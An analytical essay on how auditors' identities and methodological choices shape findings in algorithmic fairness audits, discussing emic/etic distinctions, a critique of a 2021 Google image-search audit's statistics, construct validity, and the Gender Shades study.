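# Situated knowledge and reflexivity in algorithmic fairness research: how researchers' identities shape the reading of model outputs

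## Where human judgement enters an audit of model outputs

Algorithmic fairness research studies how computer systems treat different groups of people and whether that treatment is just. One of its main tools is the algorithm audit, a systematic test in which a researcher gives an algorithm chosen inputs and analyses the outputs, which can be labels, scores, rankings, text or images. When outputs differ between groups, the auditor usually interprets the difference, for example by calling a label a stereotype or an insult. Researchers disagree about how much this interpretation, and the choices made before it, depend on who the auditor is.

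Audit studies have a long history in the social sciences, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. In the classic design, researchers send employers pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race. Auditors outside the company that runs an algorithm work in a similar way. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) describes a scheme in which a program sends requests to the platform and collects the answers, and the auditor publishes an analysis. Other auditors read source code, survey users or hire crowdworkers as testers, according to *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021).

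Engineers also use "audit" to mean a check that a product conforms to a standard, a sense that *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) takes from software development. Such an audit starts from a written specification, which research audits often lack. Bandy's review of the field, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), defines an audit as "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior", so somebody has to decide what is problematic.

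Suppose an auditor gives a captioning model, which describes photographs in words, 200 photographs of brides in saris and 200 of brides in white gowns. The word "costume" appears in 46 captions for the saris ("a woman in a red costume") and in 2 for the gowns. These figures are invented, but there are similar real cases. *Design AI so that it's fair* (Zou and Schiebinger, 2018), citing *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017), reports that image-recognition algorithms labelled a US bride in white "bride", "dress", "woman" and "wedding", and a North Indian bride "performance art" and "costume". In *Zero-Shot Captioning for Cultural Heritage* (2026), one model returned "traditional Javanese wedding costume" for a couple whose reference caption names a beskap jacket, a blangkon headpiece, batik cloth and a keris dagger. A second model returned "attire"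 for the same picture.

### Six points of judgement

To get from the photographs to a published conclusion, the auditor has to choose the question, the categories of people, the inputs, how to code the outputs, and the baseline, and then decide what any difference means.

An auditor chooses which harms to look for before examining any data. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, separate four ways in which image tags can lower a group's standing: reifying it (treating a social category as natural and fixed), stereotyping it, demeaning it and erasing it. Given captions for photographs of saris, an auditor looking for demeaning language will search for the word "costume", while one looking for erasure will search for captions that mention neither a sari nor a bride. A model that returned "a woman standing in a room" for every sari would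 pass the test for demeaning words but fail the test for erasure. The auditor also chooses whose harm to study. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, note that a caption can harm the people in the picture or the people who receive the caption, but study only harms to the people in the picture.

Where auditors work may influence what they ask. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms and found that the audits focused heavily on Western countries, especially the United States, and on English. Most of the auditors worked at institutions in the United States or a few European countries. However, the auditors' locations only partly match the countries they studied, so location does not fully explain the choice of subject.

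Next, the auditor must sort people into groups. Women in saris could be labelled Indian, South Asian, Hindu or simply women in saris, and each label includes some people and leaves out others, because women of several countries and religions wear the garment. Urman and colleagues found that audits often treat gender and race as binary. Wang and colleagues had to use existing annotations that recorded only whether the largest person in a picture looked male or female and had darker or lighter skin, and they concede that such labels may not match how people identify themselves. An auditor with only those labels could find nothing about religion, region or caste in the sari photographs. Coarse groupings can also hide differences. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) pools countries into seven World Bank regions, so a difference between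 Indian and Nepali brides would not show in the South Asian average.

The inputs matter as much. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) sets Flickr photographs for "Wedding" beside others for "Wedding in Hindi", and an auditor who searched only in English would start from a different idea of what a wedding looks like. Some researchers prefer controlled pairs. The benchmark *MiSCHiEF* (2026), for example, contains pairs of captions that differ only in religion or only in ethnicity, but also pairs that differ in both garment and country. If a model handles one of these last pairs badly, an auditor cannot tell from the result alone whether the garment or the country was responsible. The invented audit has the same weakness, because brides in saris and brides in gowns probably also differ in skin colour, jewellery and setting. As a remedy, Katzman and colleagues suggest artificially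 adding a cheongsam (a Chinese dress) to an image and checking whether the tag "costume" appears. An auditor could likewise keep the woman and change the dress to test the effect of the dress, or keep the sari and change the woman to test the effect of who wears it.

Coding means turning raw outputs into countable facts. Researchers must decide, for example, whether "traditional wedding costume" counts as an instance of "costume" or is exempt because of the word "wedding", and whether "ethnic outfit" counts as well. Such rules can change a result greatly. Wang and colleagues used word lists to search captions for demeaning words, and because one word can have several dictionary senses, they counted in three ways. In 17,360 captions for one set of pictures, they found no demeaning captions if every sense of a word had to be on a list, none if only its most common sense did, and 977 if any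 sense was enough. For a second set of 14,560 captions, the three rules gave 7, 28 and 613. Coding pictures raises the same difficulty. In the study of nationalities, an image of someone jogging in a suit was coded "impractical", while an image in which only the spectators wore traditional clothing could be coded "traditional" but never "impractical".

Judgement also enters in the choice of baseline. The model used "costume" 23 times as often for the saris as for the white gowns. But if people had captioned the same sari photographs and used the word for 30 of them, the model's excess over ordinary human usage would be only 16 captions in 200. If the model used the word as often for Scottish grooms in kilts as for the saris, the finding would look like one about regional dress in general. Wang and colleagues found that in both of their datasets, captions by humans contained more demeaning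 words than captions by the model. That result will reassure a critic who compares the model with people, but not one who thinks that no caption should demean anybody. Zou and Schiebinger use world population as a baseline when they point out that the United States, with 4% of the world's people, supplied more than 45% of the images in ImageNet, a collection on which developers often train image classifiers, while China and India, with 36%, supplied 3%.

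The auditor still has to say what the difference means. Katzman and colleagues write that the tag "costume" on a religious group's wedding clothing "trivializes the group's traditions". Their reasoning is easy to follow, since people wear costumes on stage or at parties. But English speakers also say "national costume" without disrespect, and the paper is conceptual, so its claim rests on how Katzman and colleagues read the word. Checking captions for accuracy would not settle the matter, because they argue that correct tags can also do harm, for instance when a system tags men with their professions and women with their looks.

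### Descriptive and interpretive findings

A descriptive finding is a claim about how often an output occurs for a group, given fixed categories. "The word 'costume' appears in 46 of 200 captions for saris and 2 of 200 for gowns" is one. An interpretive finding is a claim about what an output means or does to people, such as "the model demeans Hindu brides". (That sentence also changes the category on the way, since the auditor sampled garments and not religions.)

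Even descriptive findings involve judgement. A count of 46, for example, depends on which photographs the auditor picked and which words she counted. It differs from other findings in that a second auditor who accepts those decisions can repeat the count and should get 46 again, whatever her background. If she extends the word list, she will get a different number, though neither auditor will have made an error. They will then have to argue about which list suits the question.

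Interpretive findings are more than opinion because history, surveys of the people concerned and experiments with viewers can support or weaken them. When Google Photos tagged a picture of Black people "gorillas", few people needed persuading that the tag was demeaning, and Katzman and colleagues can point to a long history of that comparison being used to dehumanise Black people. "Costume" is harder to judge because there is less evidence and the word has innocent uses.

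### Emic and etic

Anthropologists have older terms for the difference between counting a thing and knowing what it means to people. The linguist Kenneth Pike introduced "emic" and "etic" in 1954 by shortening "phonemic" and "phonetic". Phonetics classifies the sounds of speech in any language, whereas phonemics identifies the contrasts that matter to the speakers of one language. Mostowlansky and Rota (2020), in *Emic and etic*, illustrate this with the letter r. A Scot and a Londoner pronounce it differently in "great", but the word stays the same, so for English speakers the two sounds are one phoneme. English r and l are separate phonemes because "rip" and "lip" are different words.

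Pike extended the contrast to all human behaviour. An etic description uses categories that an outside observer draws up in advance and means to apply across cultures. An emic reading interprets behaviour in the terms of the people concerned, whether or not they could state those terms. In Pike's example, two members of a parliament make the same statement, one to promote a bill and the other to obstruct it. Their statements have the same etic description but different emic readings. Pike valued both but treated etic description mainly as a starting point that the researcher gradually replaces.

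The anthropologist Marvin Harris adopted the terms "emic" and "etic" but treated etic analysis as a goal in its own right, because he wanted a science that could explain behaviour by causes of which the people themselves might be unaware. In Harris (1976), *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*, emic statements rest on distinctions that the actors find meaningful or appropriate, and etic statements on distinctions "judged appropriate by the community of scientific observers". He also insisted that the way to learn what people think is to ask them. In a small Brazilian town, he saw children going to school in one shoe. The children and their parents told him that two shoes were better, but that brothers and sisters were sharing a pair to save money. From observation alone, it had seemed reasonable to infer that the children preferred to go barefoot.

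An auditor who infers an insult from 46 captions, like Harris before he asked about the shoes, has not yet checked her interpretation with the people it concerns. She may be right, but the count doesn't show whether the captions are insulting. Linguists identify phonemes by swapping one sound for another and asking a native speaker whether the word has changed. She could similarly replace "costume" with "attire" and ask women who married in saris whether the caption now means something else.

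Pike and Harris never agreed on the status of the observer's categories. Pike held that etic categories are simply the emic categories of scientists. Harris replied that if this were true, there could be no science of social life. The dispute also applies to audits, where "skin tone" and "demeaning" are terms from one research community.

"Emic" and "etic" describe accounts, while "insider" and "outsider" describe people, according to whether they belong to the group an output is about. Harris observed that insiders give etic descriptions when they answer in the observer's categories, so an Indian auditor who counts words from a fixed list is doing etic work. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (2024) gave annotators a somewhat emic rule, which was to write answers that most of their cultural group would accept, such as "Naan" rather than "Indian bread". Knowledge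 also varies within a group, and the same instructions provided background information for annotators who did not recognise an item from their own culture.

"Emic" is ambiguous when applied to a model's output, because "the people concerned" could be several groups. The bride might say "sari", or use a more exact name for the weave. Users of the caption may want something else. Developers often name blind and low-vision people as the intended users, and one of them might prefer "a red silk sari with gold embroidery" or need to be told what a sari is. The designers also build their own terms into instructions and label sets. One of the datasets that Wang and colleagues used has labels for only 80 types of object.

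Some writers might also call the model's learned categories emic because they are internal to the system that produced the word. The model may, for example, have grouped saris with stage dress because both involve bright cloth and heavy jewellery. Researchers can test that guess by altering images or examining the model's internal representations. By Harris's standard the result would still be etic, since it comes from observing behaviour and mechanism rather than from talking with a participant. Anyone who proposes an "emic" audit therefore has to say whether they mean the bride's terms, which bear on whether "costume" is demeaning, or the model's categories, which bear on why the word appeared.

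### The auditor's own place

Positionality is a person's social position (gender, race, caste, class, nationality, profession, institution) as it bears on their research. The concept does not predict whether an auditor who grew up among women in saris would notice at once that a model had labelled a sari "costume", or would find the label too familiar to remark on.

Reflexivity is the practice of examining how one's own position and choices shape one's findings. Mostowlansky and Rota describe a related distinction that the sociologist Niklas Luhmann drew between first-order observers, who look at the world from a perspective without noticing that it is one, and second-order observers, who examine how people observe. A reflexive auditor examines how she herself observes, and asks why she took the white gown as her baseline.

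Intersubjective validation is the support a finding gains when several people examine it and agree. Harris wanted research procedures that independent observers could repeat, and he held that the validity of results rests on those observers' consensus. Two careful coders may be enough to validate the count of "costume", but it is much less clear whose agreement should matter for the claim that the word demeans.

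Researchers hold four competing views on how an auditor's identity bears on an audit. Some hold that a sound audit does not depend on who conducts it, because explicit methods and replication remove the auditor's influence. Others hold, with Donna Haraway, that knowledge is situated, meaning that it reflects the knower's position, and many of them add that people in some social positions can see more than others. A third group asks researchers to examine and declare their own position, as one team did in a 2021 audit of Google image search. A fourth expects objectivity to come from criticism among people in different positions. They disagree partly about facts: whether raters from different groups judge the same outputs differently, whether analysts with the same data reach different results, whether members of a group see harms that outsiders miss, and whether social hierarchy affects which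 findings researchers make and which ones others believe. They also disagree about authority, in particular how much weight a bride's own reading of the label "costume" should carry when the auditor reads it differently.

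## A 2021 audit of Google image search whose authors considered their own identities

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (2021), in *Beyond Algorithmic Bias*, audited the Google feature that lets people search with a picture instead of words. Google returns a short text label, some links and a set of similar images. For a photograph of an African woman in traditional dress, the label was "most black women in the world". Cases like this prompted the researchers to ask how the labels varied with the race, gender and age of the person pictured, and what culture the labels reflected. They also considered how their own identities affected their answers. The figures and wording below come from the preprint, which includes a statistical appendix. The study also appeared in the journal *Social Science Computer Review*.

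### Design

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya took their test images from UTKFace, a collection of faces from the internet labeled by age, gender (two categories) and race (white, Black, Asian, Indian and "other", which consists mainly of Latinx people). They submitted 24,100 portraits twice, once as the original photograph, which might show the body and background, and once as a close-up of the face, for a total of 48,200 prompts. A program uploaded the images from an anonymous browser, to minimize how much Google tailored its results, and through a German internet address, to see whether location mattered. It apparently did, since one of the most common labels for Black people was the German word "Frisur" (hairstyle).

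Google returned 17,944 distinct labels, among them "happy african with laptop" and "old lady on beach". The researchers used software to detect languages, names and parts of speech. They then went through all the labels by hand, looking for adjectives about appearance, for stereotypes and for oversimplifications. To measure how varied each group's labels were, they calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

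where pᵢ is the share of the group's labels that consist of label i. Entropy is zero if everyone in the group gets the same label. It rises as the labels become more numerous and more evenly spread.

Next, they picked 39 adjectives and fitted a multinomial logistic regression to estimate how the odds of receiving each adjective, rather than a label outside the list, vary with a person's characteristics. The six predictors are age, being female, and being Black, Asian, Indian or "other", with white men as the baseline. For the word "human", the coefficient for Black faces is 1.05, so the odds of that label were about 2.9 times (e^1.05) as high for Black faces as for white faces of the same age and gender. The model has no terms for combinations of race and gender, so the factor for being Black is the same for women and men.

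In the last part of the audit, the researchers "studied up", which means they made powerful people the object of research. They took 180 stills from YouTube videos of 18 current or former technology executives and founders, nine men and nine women, including Mark Zuckerberg, Sheryl Sandberg and Google's own Sundar Pichai. Google normally recognises such people and returns their names, so the researchers used frames it had not indexed.

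### Results

Most labels described how people looked. About 13.6% contained a celebrity's name, 6.9% a racial or ethnic group and 4.3% an age. English was the main language of the labels for every racial group, but 10% of those for Asian faces were in Chinese.

About 15% of labels implied a gender, and the researchers compared these with the genders recorded in UTKFace. The two sources agreed for 98% of white men, 93% of Black men, 92% of Indian men and 88% of Asian men. For women, agreement was 97% or 98% in all four groups. Most disagreements therefore involved non-white men whom Google had given a female label such as "girl".

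Entropy was highest for white men, at 5.9, and lowest for "other" women, at 4.7. In the regression, women received "beautiful" more often than men and "smart" less often. Asian and Indian faces received "rich" less often than white faces.

The contrast was sharpest among the executives. Google returned 45 distinct labels for the men and 13 for the women. "Blond" and "girl" made up 81% of the women's labels, whereas the men's most common label, "gentleman", made up 30%. Google identified the person or their profession 22% of the time for men and 6% of the time for women. It also mislabelled some of the men, calling Jeff Bezos a nerd and Eric Schmidt a police officer.

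### The algorithm as a member of a culture

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya wanted to know more than how often each label occurred. They write that they would ideally have studied the engineers and owners who shaped the system, but Google's secrecy prevented this. They turned instead to the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's theory of cultural reproduction, in which people absorb their society's values and hierarchies at home and at school, then pass them on through what they say and do. By analogy, the researchers treated the algorithm as a subject that had learned a culture from its training data and its makers' decisions, and they called the audit an interrogation.

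Bourdieu called the lasting dispositions that a person acquires in this way "habitus". He described habitus as both structured and structuring, because a person's upbringing forms it and it then shapes what the person does. The researchers apply both ideas to Google, arguing that designers and data formed the algorithm's tendencies and that the labels in turn influence the people who search. They therefore hold the system's owners and designers responsible for the results. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, announcing a talk by the pair, similarly called the algorithm a "window" onto its designers' attitudes.

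Google's image labels are not clear evidence of its designers' attitudes. If Google returns "hottest hong kong women", the phrase may come from an engineer's choice of label set, from captions on web pages or from what users type. All three would fit Bourdieu's theory, and the researchers had no evidence to distinguish them because they examined neither the training data nor the designers. They concede that the labels may repeat associations made by earlier users, but argue that Google should still prevent the harm. That is a reasonable argument about responsibility and doesn't depend on knowing what any engineer believes, but the claim about designers' attitudes does depend on it.

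### What the authors write about themselves

In a few sentences on identity, Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya cite Donna Haraway and call all knowledge gained by building or analysing an algorithm situated. They note that "the study is performed by a black female and a white male". They say they reflect on what this means for interpreting the labels "in emic terms" and for arriving at "intersubjectively generated knowledge", presumably a reading that both of them could accept. They add that their places in the social hierarchy limit how much of it they can uncover.

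The authors do not specify whether "emic" refers to the terms used by the people in the photographs, by the authors themselves or even by the algorithm. If an emic reading requires belonging to the group pictured, they could, by their own description, give one for only two of UTKFace's ten combinations of race and gender. Neither could then give an emic reading of the labels for Asian men, the group for which Google and UTKFace disagreed most about gender.

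The authors also do not describe how they read the labels. They write "we" throughout and do not say, in the preprint or its appendix of regression coefficients, whether both of them read all 17,944 labels or divided the work, or who chose the adjectives. They report no rate of agreement, give no example of a label on which they differed, and do not explain how they settled differences. A reader therefore cannot tell whether two other authors would have reached different findings.

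The authors' identities might have affected how they read the labels. In the appendix, the odds of the label "natural" are about 16 times as high for Black faces as for white ones. Many Black women use "natural" for hair that they have not chemically straightened, and someone who knows this will read the label differently from someone who thinks it refers to make-up. The authors list the word under "feature" and do not discuss it. They do connect "afro" and "buzz-cut" with the politics of Black hair, but they rely on published research that a reader of any background could have looked up. Even a short log of the labels that only one author understood without explanation would have shown what their different positions contributed.

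### Which findings need a reader

Many of the audit's results, such as the entropies and agreement rates, are descriptive. The table lists four places where the researchers also interpret a count.

| What the researchers counted | What they conclude |
|---|---|
| "Human" is more frequent for Black, Asian and Indian faces than for white ones | Google reduces non-white people to the least that a label could convey |
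| "Beautiful", "handsome" and "ugly" are all more frequent for Black faces | Google dwells on the looks of non-white people |
| "Player" is common for Black men, and "businessperson" for Asian and white men | Google assumes stereotyped careers |
| "Blond" and "girl" make up 81% of the labels for female executives | Google represents even powerful women in a biased way |

"Human" is the hardest of these labels to interpret. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya argue that, though correct, it implies that being human is assumed for white people but must be stated for others. A reader who knows how often racists have denied that Black people are fully human may find this persuasive. But "human" could also be a fallback that the system returns when it finds no closer match. An engineer who remembered the "gorillas" scandal at Google Photos might even think it a prudent one. If blurring photographs of white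 men made "human" more common, that would support the fallback explanation. It would not settle whether the label insults the people who receive it, and Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya did not ask any of them.

The researchers count both "beautiful" and "ugly" as evidence of a fixation on appearance. This is consistent, since a system's labels could focus on appearance while praising some people and insulting others, but it makes the interpretation hard to refute. If "beautiful" had been rarer for Black faces, the same researchers could have read this as a denial of Black beauty, and many readers would have agreed. The association could also come from web pages written to celebrate Black beauty. To choose between these readings, an auditor would need to trace where the phrases came from or show the labels to Black viewers.

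"Ugly" also seems to have been very rare. By a rough calculation from the coefficients, Google returned it about twice in roughly 20,000 prompts with white faces and seven or eight times in roughly 9,000 with Black faces. This assumes each prompt entered the model once. If the researchers split the labels into separate words, the numbers would be somewhat higher. Anyone with the saved results could look at those images one by one, which would probably be more informative than the coefficient.

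The researchers write that Google gave the label "hot" mostly to non-white women, which they see as exoticising. However, about 58% of the faces in UTKFace are non-white, so a label applied at the same rate to every group would also go mostly to non-white people. In the regression, "hot" is more frequent for Indian faces than for white ones, less frequent for Asian faces, and not significantly different for Black faces. Labels with superlatives, such as "best african beautiful girls", are better evidence of exoticising, because the researchers found none that named white people.

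The label "girl" for a chief financial officer needs much less interpretation. "Blond" may be accurate for several of the women, but hair colour did not dominate the men's labels in the same way.

### Checks that need no particular identity

Three of the audit's results depend on statistical or factual assumptions that a reader of any background can test. One is the ranking by entropy. The researchers take the high figure for white men as a sign of richer descriptions and a preference for men and white people. But entropy estimated from a sample tends to rise with the size of the sample. Suppose Google treated two groups identically and drew the labels for both evenly from the same 1,000. The true entropy for each group would be 6.9 (ln 1,000). A sample of 100 faces could show at most 4.6 (ln 100), even if every face had a different label, while a sample of 10,000 would come very close to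 6.9.

The groups in UTKFace differ greatly in size. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) gives the counts for a version with 24,085 images, almost exactly as many as in the audit. The table lists these counts beside the entropies that Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya report.

| Group | Images | Entropy, men | Entropy, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10,207 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
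| Black | 4,555 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 4,027 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Asian | 3,585 | 4.9 | not reported |
| Other | 1,711 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Among women, the entropies follow the same order as the group sizes. The same is true among men, except that "other" men score slightly higher than Asian men. The researchers do not state the base of their logarithm, which affects the figures but not their order. Many labels were rare, with more than one distinct label for every three prompts, and a small sample misses many of these.

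UTKFace has only about 9% more men than women overall, so sample size probably doesn't explain the gap of 0.3 between white men and white women. Celebrity names could contribute, since each recognised celebrity adds a distinct label and makes the group look more richly described. An auditor could correct for unequal groups by drawing the same number of images from each, recalculating the entropy, and repeating this many times, then leave out the names to see how much of the gap remained. The comparison of executives already avoids the problem of size because it used 90 images of men and 90 of women, although ten stills of one person are not ten independent cases.

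With 39 adjectives and 6 predictors, the regression involves 234 tests. If none of the associations were real, about 12 would still pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 by chance. The tables actually contain 41 different words, which makes 246 tests, but the expected number is still about 12. The appendix marks 63 coefficients as significant, 49 of them at the stricter level of 0.01, where chance alone would produce two or three. Chance therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, and the labels do vary with race, gender and age.

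The findings for individual words are less secure. Fourteen coefficients fall between the two thresholds, where chance alone would produce about ten. They include the findings that women received "smart" less often, that Black and Indian faces received "bad" more often, and that Asian faces received "good" and "rich" less often. Much of the argument that Google associates white men with virtue and status rests on these words. Better-supported results also fit that argument, notably that women received "good" less often and Indian faces received "rich" less often. However, there may be more than 12 false positives, because every face entered the audit twice and the researchers mention no correction for this.

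The main table and the appendix also differ in places. In the main table, "kind" is significantly rarer for Black faces and "good" for Indian faces, but the appendix marks neither as significant. "Sad" is linked to Asian faces in the main table and to Indian faces in the appendix. The researchers' discussion follows the main table, including on Black people and kindness.

Significance tests can miss real patterns as well as produce false ones. The largest positive coefficient for any racial group is 6.22, for "tribal" and Black faces, and it is not significant. This can happen when a word almost never occurs in the baseline group, because the model then estimates a very large ratio with a very large margin of error. An auditor looking for stereotypes would want to see those images whatever the p-value. A significant gap can also be tiny. Nemavhola, Viriri and Chibaya (2026), in *Reassessing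 demographic bias in face attribute classification*, tested other models on UTKFace and found a difference of 1.9 percentage points in accuracy between men and women. The difference was significant at about p = 0.0001, but the effect size was very small (Cohen's d of 0.05). They criticise studies of bias in face analysis for reporting gaps between groups without any measure of uncertainty, a criticism that applies to the audit's entropies and gender agreement rates.

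Those agreement rates also depend on what UTKFace counts as a correct answer. AICIP, the group that distributes the collection, states that an algorithm called DEX estimated each person's age, gender and race, and that a human annotator then checked the results. ETH Zurich's *IMDB-WIKI* page describes DEX as a method for estimating apparent age, trained on photographs of celebrities, so it is unclear how the race labels were produced. Nobody asked the people in the pictures to confirm their labels. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya acknowledge all this and call the labels approximations, yet they describe Asian men as "misclassified". The 0.88 figure is the rate at which Google's results matched labels produced by another algorithm and checked by a person, and either could have been wrong when they differed.

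Other research suggests that UTKFace itself may be part of the explanation. In *FairGRAPE*, Lin, Kim and Joo (2022) trained a gender classifier on UTKFace, and its predictions also matched the collection's labels least often for Asian faces (89.6%, against 94.1% for white, 95.1% for Black and 93.7% for Indian faces). With a different model and another collection, FairFace, the figure for East Asian faces was about average, at 94.7%, and the lowest was for Black faces. In *Analysis of Race and Gender Bias in Deep Age Estimation Models*, Puc, Štruc and Grm (2020) found that two models, neither of them the one Google used, estimated age much less accurately for Asian men than for Asian women in UTKFace.

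Age could be one reason for the gap. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya note that labels about babies and children were most common for Indian, Asian and "other" faces because of the mix of images in UTKFace, and a baby's gender is hard to tell from its face. Comparing only adults would show how much age matters. If the gap remained, new annotators could label the disputed images without seeing either existing answer.

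The saved labels would be enough for most of these checks, but running the audit again would be harder. Pearce et al. (2026) report in *From authority to similarity* that the way Google orders information has become more complex and more opaque to researchers.

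## The view that a sound audit does not depend on who does it

Some researchers think that readers of any background should be able to check every genuine finding, as they can with the entropy ranking in the Google audit. They consider an audit unfinished if it needs a particular kind of author.

### Discovery, justification and universalism

The argument for this view starts from a distinction between how a person arrives at an idea and what gives other people reason to accept it, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach named discovery and justification in 1938. A woman who married in a sari may decide to audit captioning models because an app once called her dress a costume. Her experience explains why she ran the test, but it adds nothing to the evidence from the 46 captions she counted. A man who had never seen a sari and picked the same photographs at random would have as much evidence.

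The view also relies on a rule for justifying claims, which the sociologist Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, called universalism. Under this rule, scientists should judge claims by "preestablished impersonal criteria", regardless of the claimant's race, nationality, religion, class or personal qualities. Merton was writing when Nazi physicists were contrasting "Aryan" science with a supposedly inferior non-Aryan kind, and he replied that no Nuremberg decree could invalidate the Haber process, the industrial method for making ammonia. He knew that scientists break the rule, as German, French and English scholars did in 1914 when they disparaged one another's science on national grounds. But he argued that people could condemn this as bias only because they accepted the rule. He also granted that a society's culture may lead its scientists to notice some problems and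 miss others, but considered this separate from whether their claims are valid.

An audit can meet impersonal criteria if the auditor fixes and publishes a protocol that includes the photographs, the word list and the version of the model. The protocol must also cover the analysis, since analysts can get different results from the same data. If a rival reruns the audit and counts 20 instead of 46, the first auditor cannot defend her count by citing her experience of wearing saris. So an auditor's identity may explain a finding, but it can neither support nor weaken it. This also protects auditors, because a company cannot dismiss an audit on the ground that its author is an activist.

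In practice, readers treat an auditor's identity as evidence. Most would rightly be warier of an audit of Google by a Google employee. A defender of universalism can accept this and reply that identity affects how far to trust a claim only until someone has checked it. This reply works less well for systems that change or that outsiders can no longer query, because readers may never be able to check the findings of those audits.

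### Constructs and how to test them

Auditors can count words easily, but they also want to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as unfairness or contempt. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) borrow a method for this from the quantitative social sciences. They call the abstract thing a construct and the rule for measuring it an operationalisation. Researchers then test the measurements for reliability (whether similar inputs give similar results) and construct validity (whether the measurements capture the construct). One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which suggests that the scores were unreliable, since few teachers change that much.

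Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that US healthcare providers use to choose patients for programmes offering extra care. The construct it is meant to measure is how much a patient would benefit. The designers assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and many of them used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. The software therefore predicts future costs from past costs.

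Cost seems a plausible measure of health need because sick people tend to cost more (face validity), but it also depends on whether patients can get care (a failure of content validity). If the scores measured need alone, many of the patients selected should be Black, given Black patients' worse average health in the United States. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% were Black in one such system, which suggests the scores were measuring something else (discriminant validity). Black and white patients with similar predicted costs also differed in health (predictive validity), so using the scores would widen the existing health gap (consequential validity). Two further tests are whether the measurements agree with established measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and whether they support sensible hypotheses about it (hypothesis validity).

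A Black patient who had gone without treatment might have suspected the flaw before anyone else, but the evidence for it is in costs and health records that an analyst of any race can compare.

With the same method, researchers can ask what "demeaning" means and whether the word "costume" is a valid measure of it, instead of asking whether a white man is entitled to say that "costume" demeans Hindu brides. Blurring photographs to see what makes Google return "human" would be a test of discriminant validity.

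Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the approach to generative AI. They separate a loose background concept, an explicit definition, a measuring instrument and the measurements. In the sari audit, these would be the everyday idea of an insult, a written account of what counts as one, the word list and the count of 46. Wallach and colleagues argue that this separation lets people with different perspectives join the debate about concepts, which requires no programming. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) reports that there has been little work on how to bring communities into that debate. In the sari audit, women who married in saris could help write the definition, and anybody could then apply it.

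However, validity tests cannot always show which definition of fairness to use. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a program that estimates a US defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be correct, and researchers later proved that a system like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the groups' rates of reoffending differ. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that such disputes are about values, and they criticise Northpointe for calling its method "objective", since measurement always involves assumptions.

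Jacobs and Wallach therefore don't share the strongest version of the view that their method supports. A stated definition lets readers see and reject the auditor's values, but it doesn't remove them. They also leave out agreement between raters, which they consider less relevant to quantitative methods, but it is probably the first thing to check in an audit where people decide whether a label is an insult.

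### *Gender Shades*

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of face analysis, fits the argument from discovery and justification well. Joy Buolamwini, who is Black, has described in talks how face-detection software failed to find her face until she put on a white mask. The paper came later and does not mention the episode, and its error rates would be the same if the episode had never happened.

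Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female. Two existing collections of faces were unsuitable because about 80% and 86% of the people in them had lighter skin, so they gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high share of women in parliament and their range of skin colour.

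The researchers labelled skin type rather than race, because racial categories vary between countries and people within one category can look very different. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, developed by dermatologists, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). For the two older collections, one author assigned the skin types alone. For the new one, three annotators, including both authors, labelled gender and skin type, and a surgical dermatologist, Helen Raynham, supplied the definitive skin types. The annotators inferred gender from names, titles such as "Ms", and appearance, and nobody asked the politicians. The researchers then grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so that a one-step error would usually not change a person's group.

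The table gives the percentage of each group that the programs misclassified in April and May 2017.

| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which could have produced a gap by itself. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces. The error rates for darker women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, while those for lighter men were zero for Microsoft and Face++ and 1.6% for IBM. Image quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. This result does not prove that skin colour caused the errors, and the researchers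 suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data.

The skin and gender labels involve judgement. The researchers acknowledge that the Fitzpatrick scale has three categories for people whom others see as white and is coarse for everyone else, and raters can disagree about where a face belongs on it. They also call the division into male and female reductionist, and note that the companies never documented whether their programs were meant to detect gender identity or biological sex. But the main result is hard to attribute to the annotators. IBM's program misclassified the gender of about 94 of some 270 darker-skinned women. Those errors could be the annotators' fault only if dozens of male politicians had been listed under women's names and titles. The difference in error rates between all women and all men (20.3%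 and 5.6% for IBM) does not depend on the skin labels.

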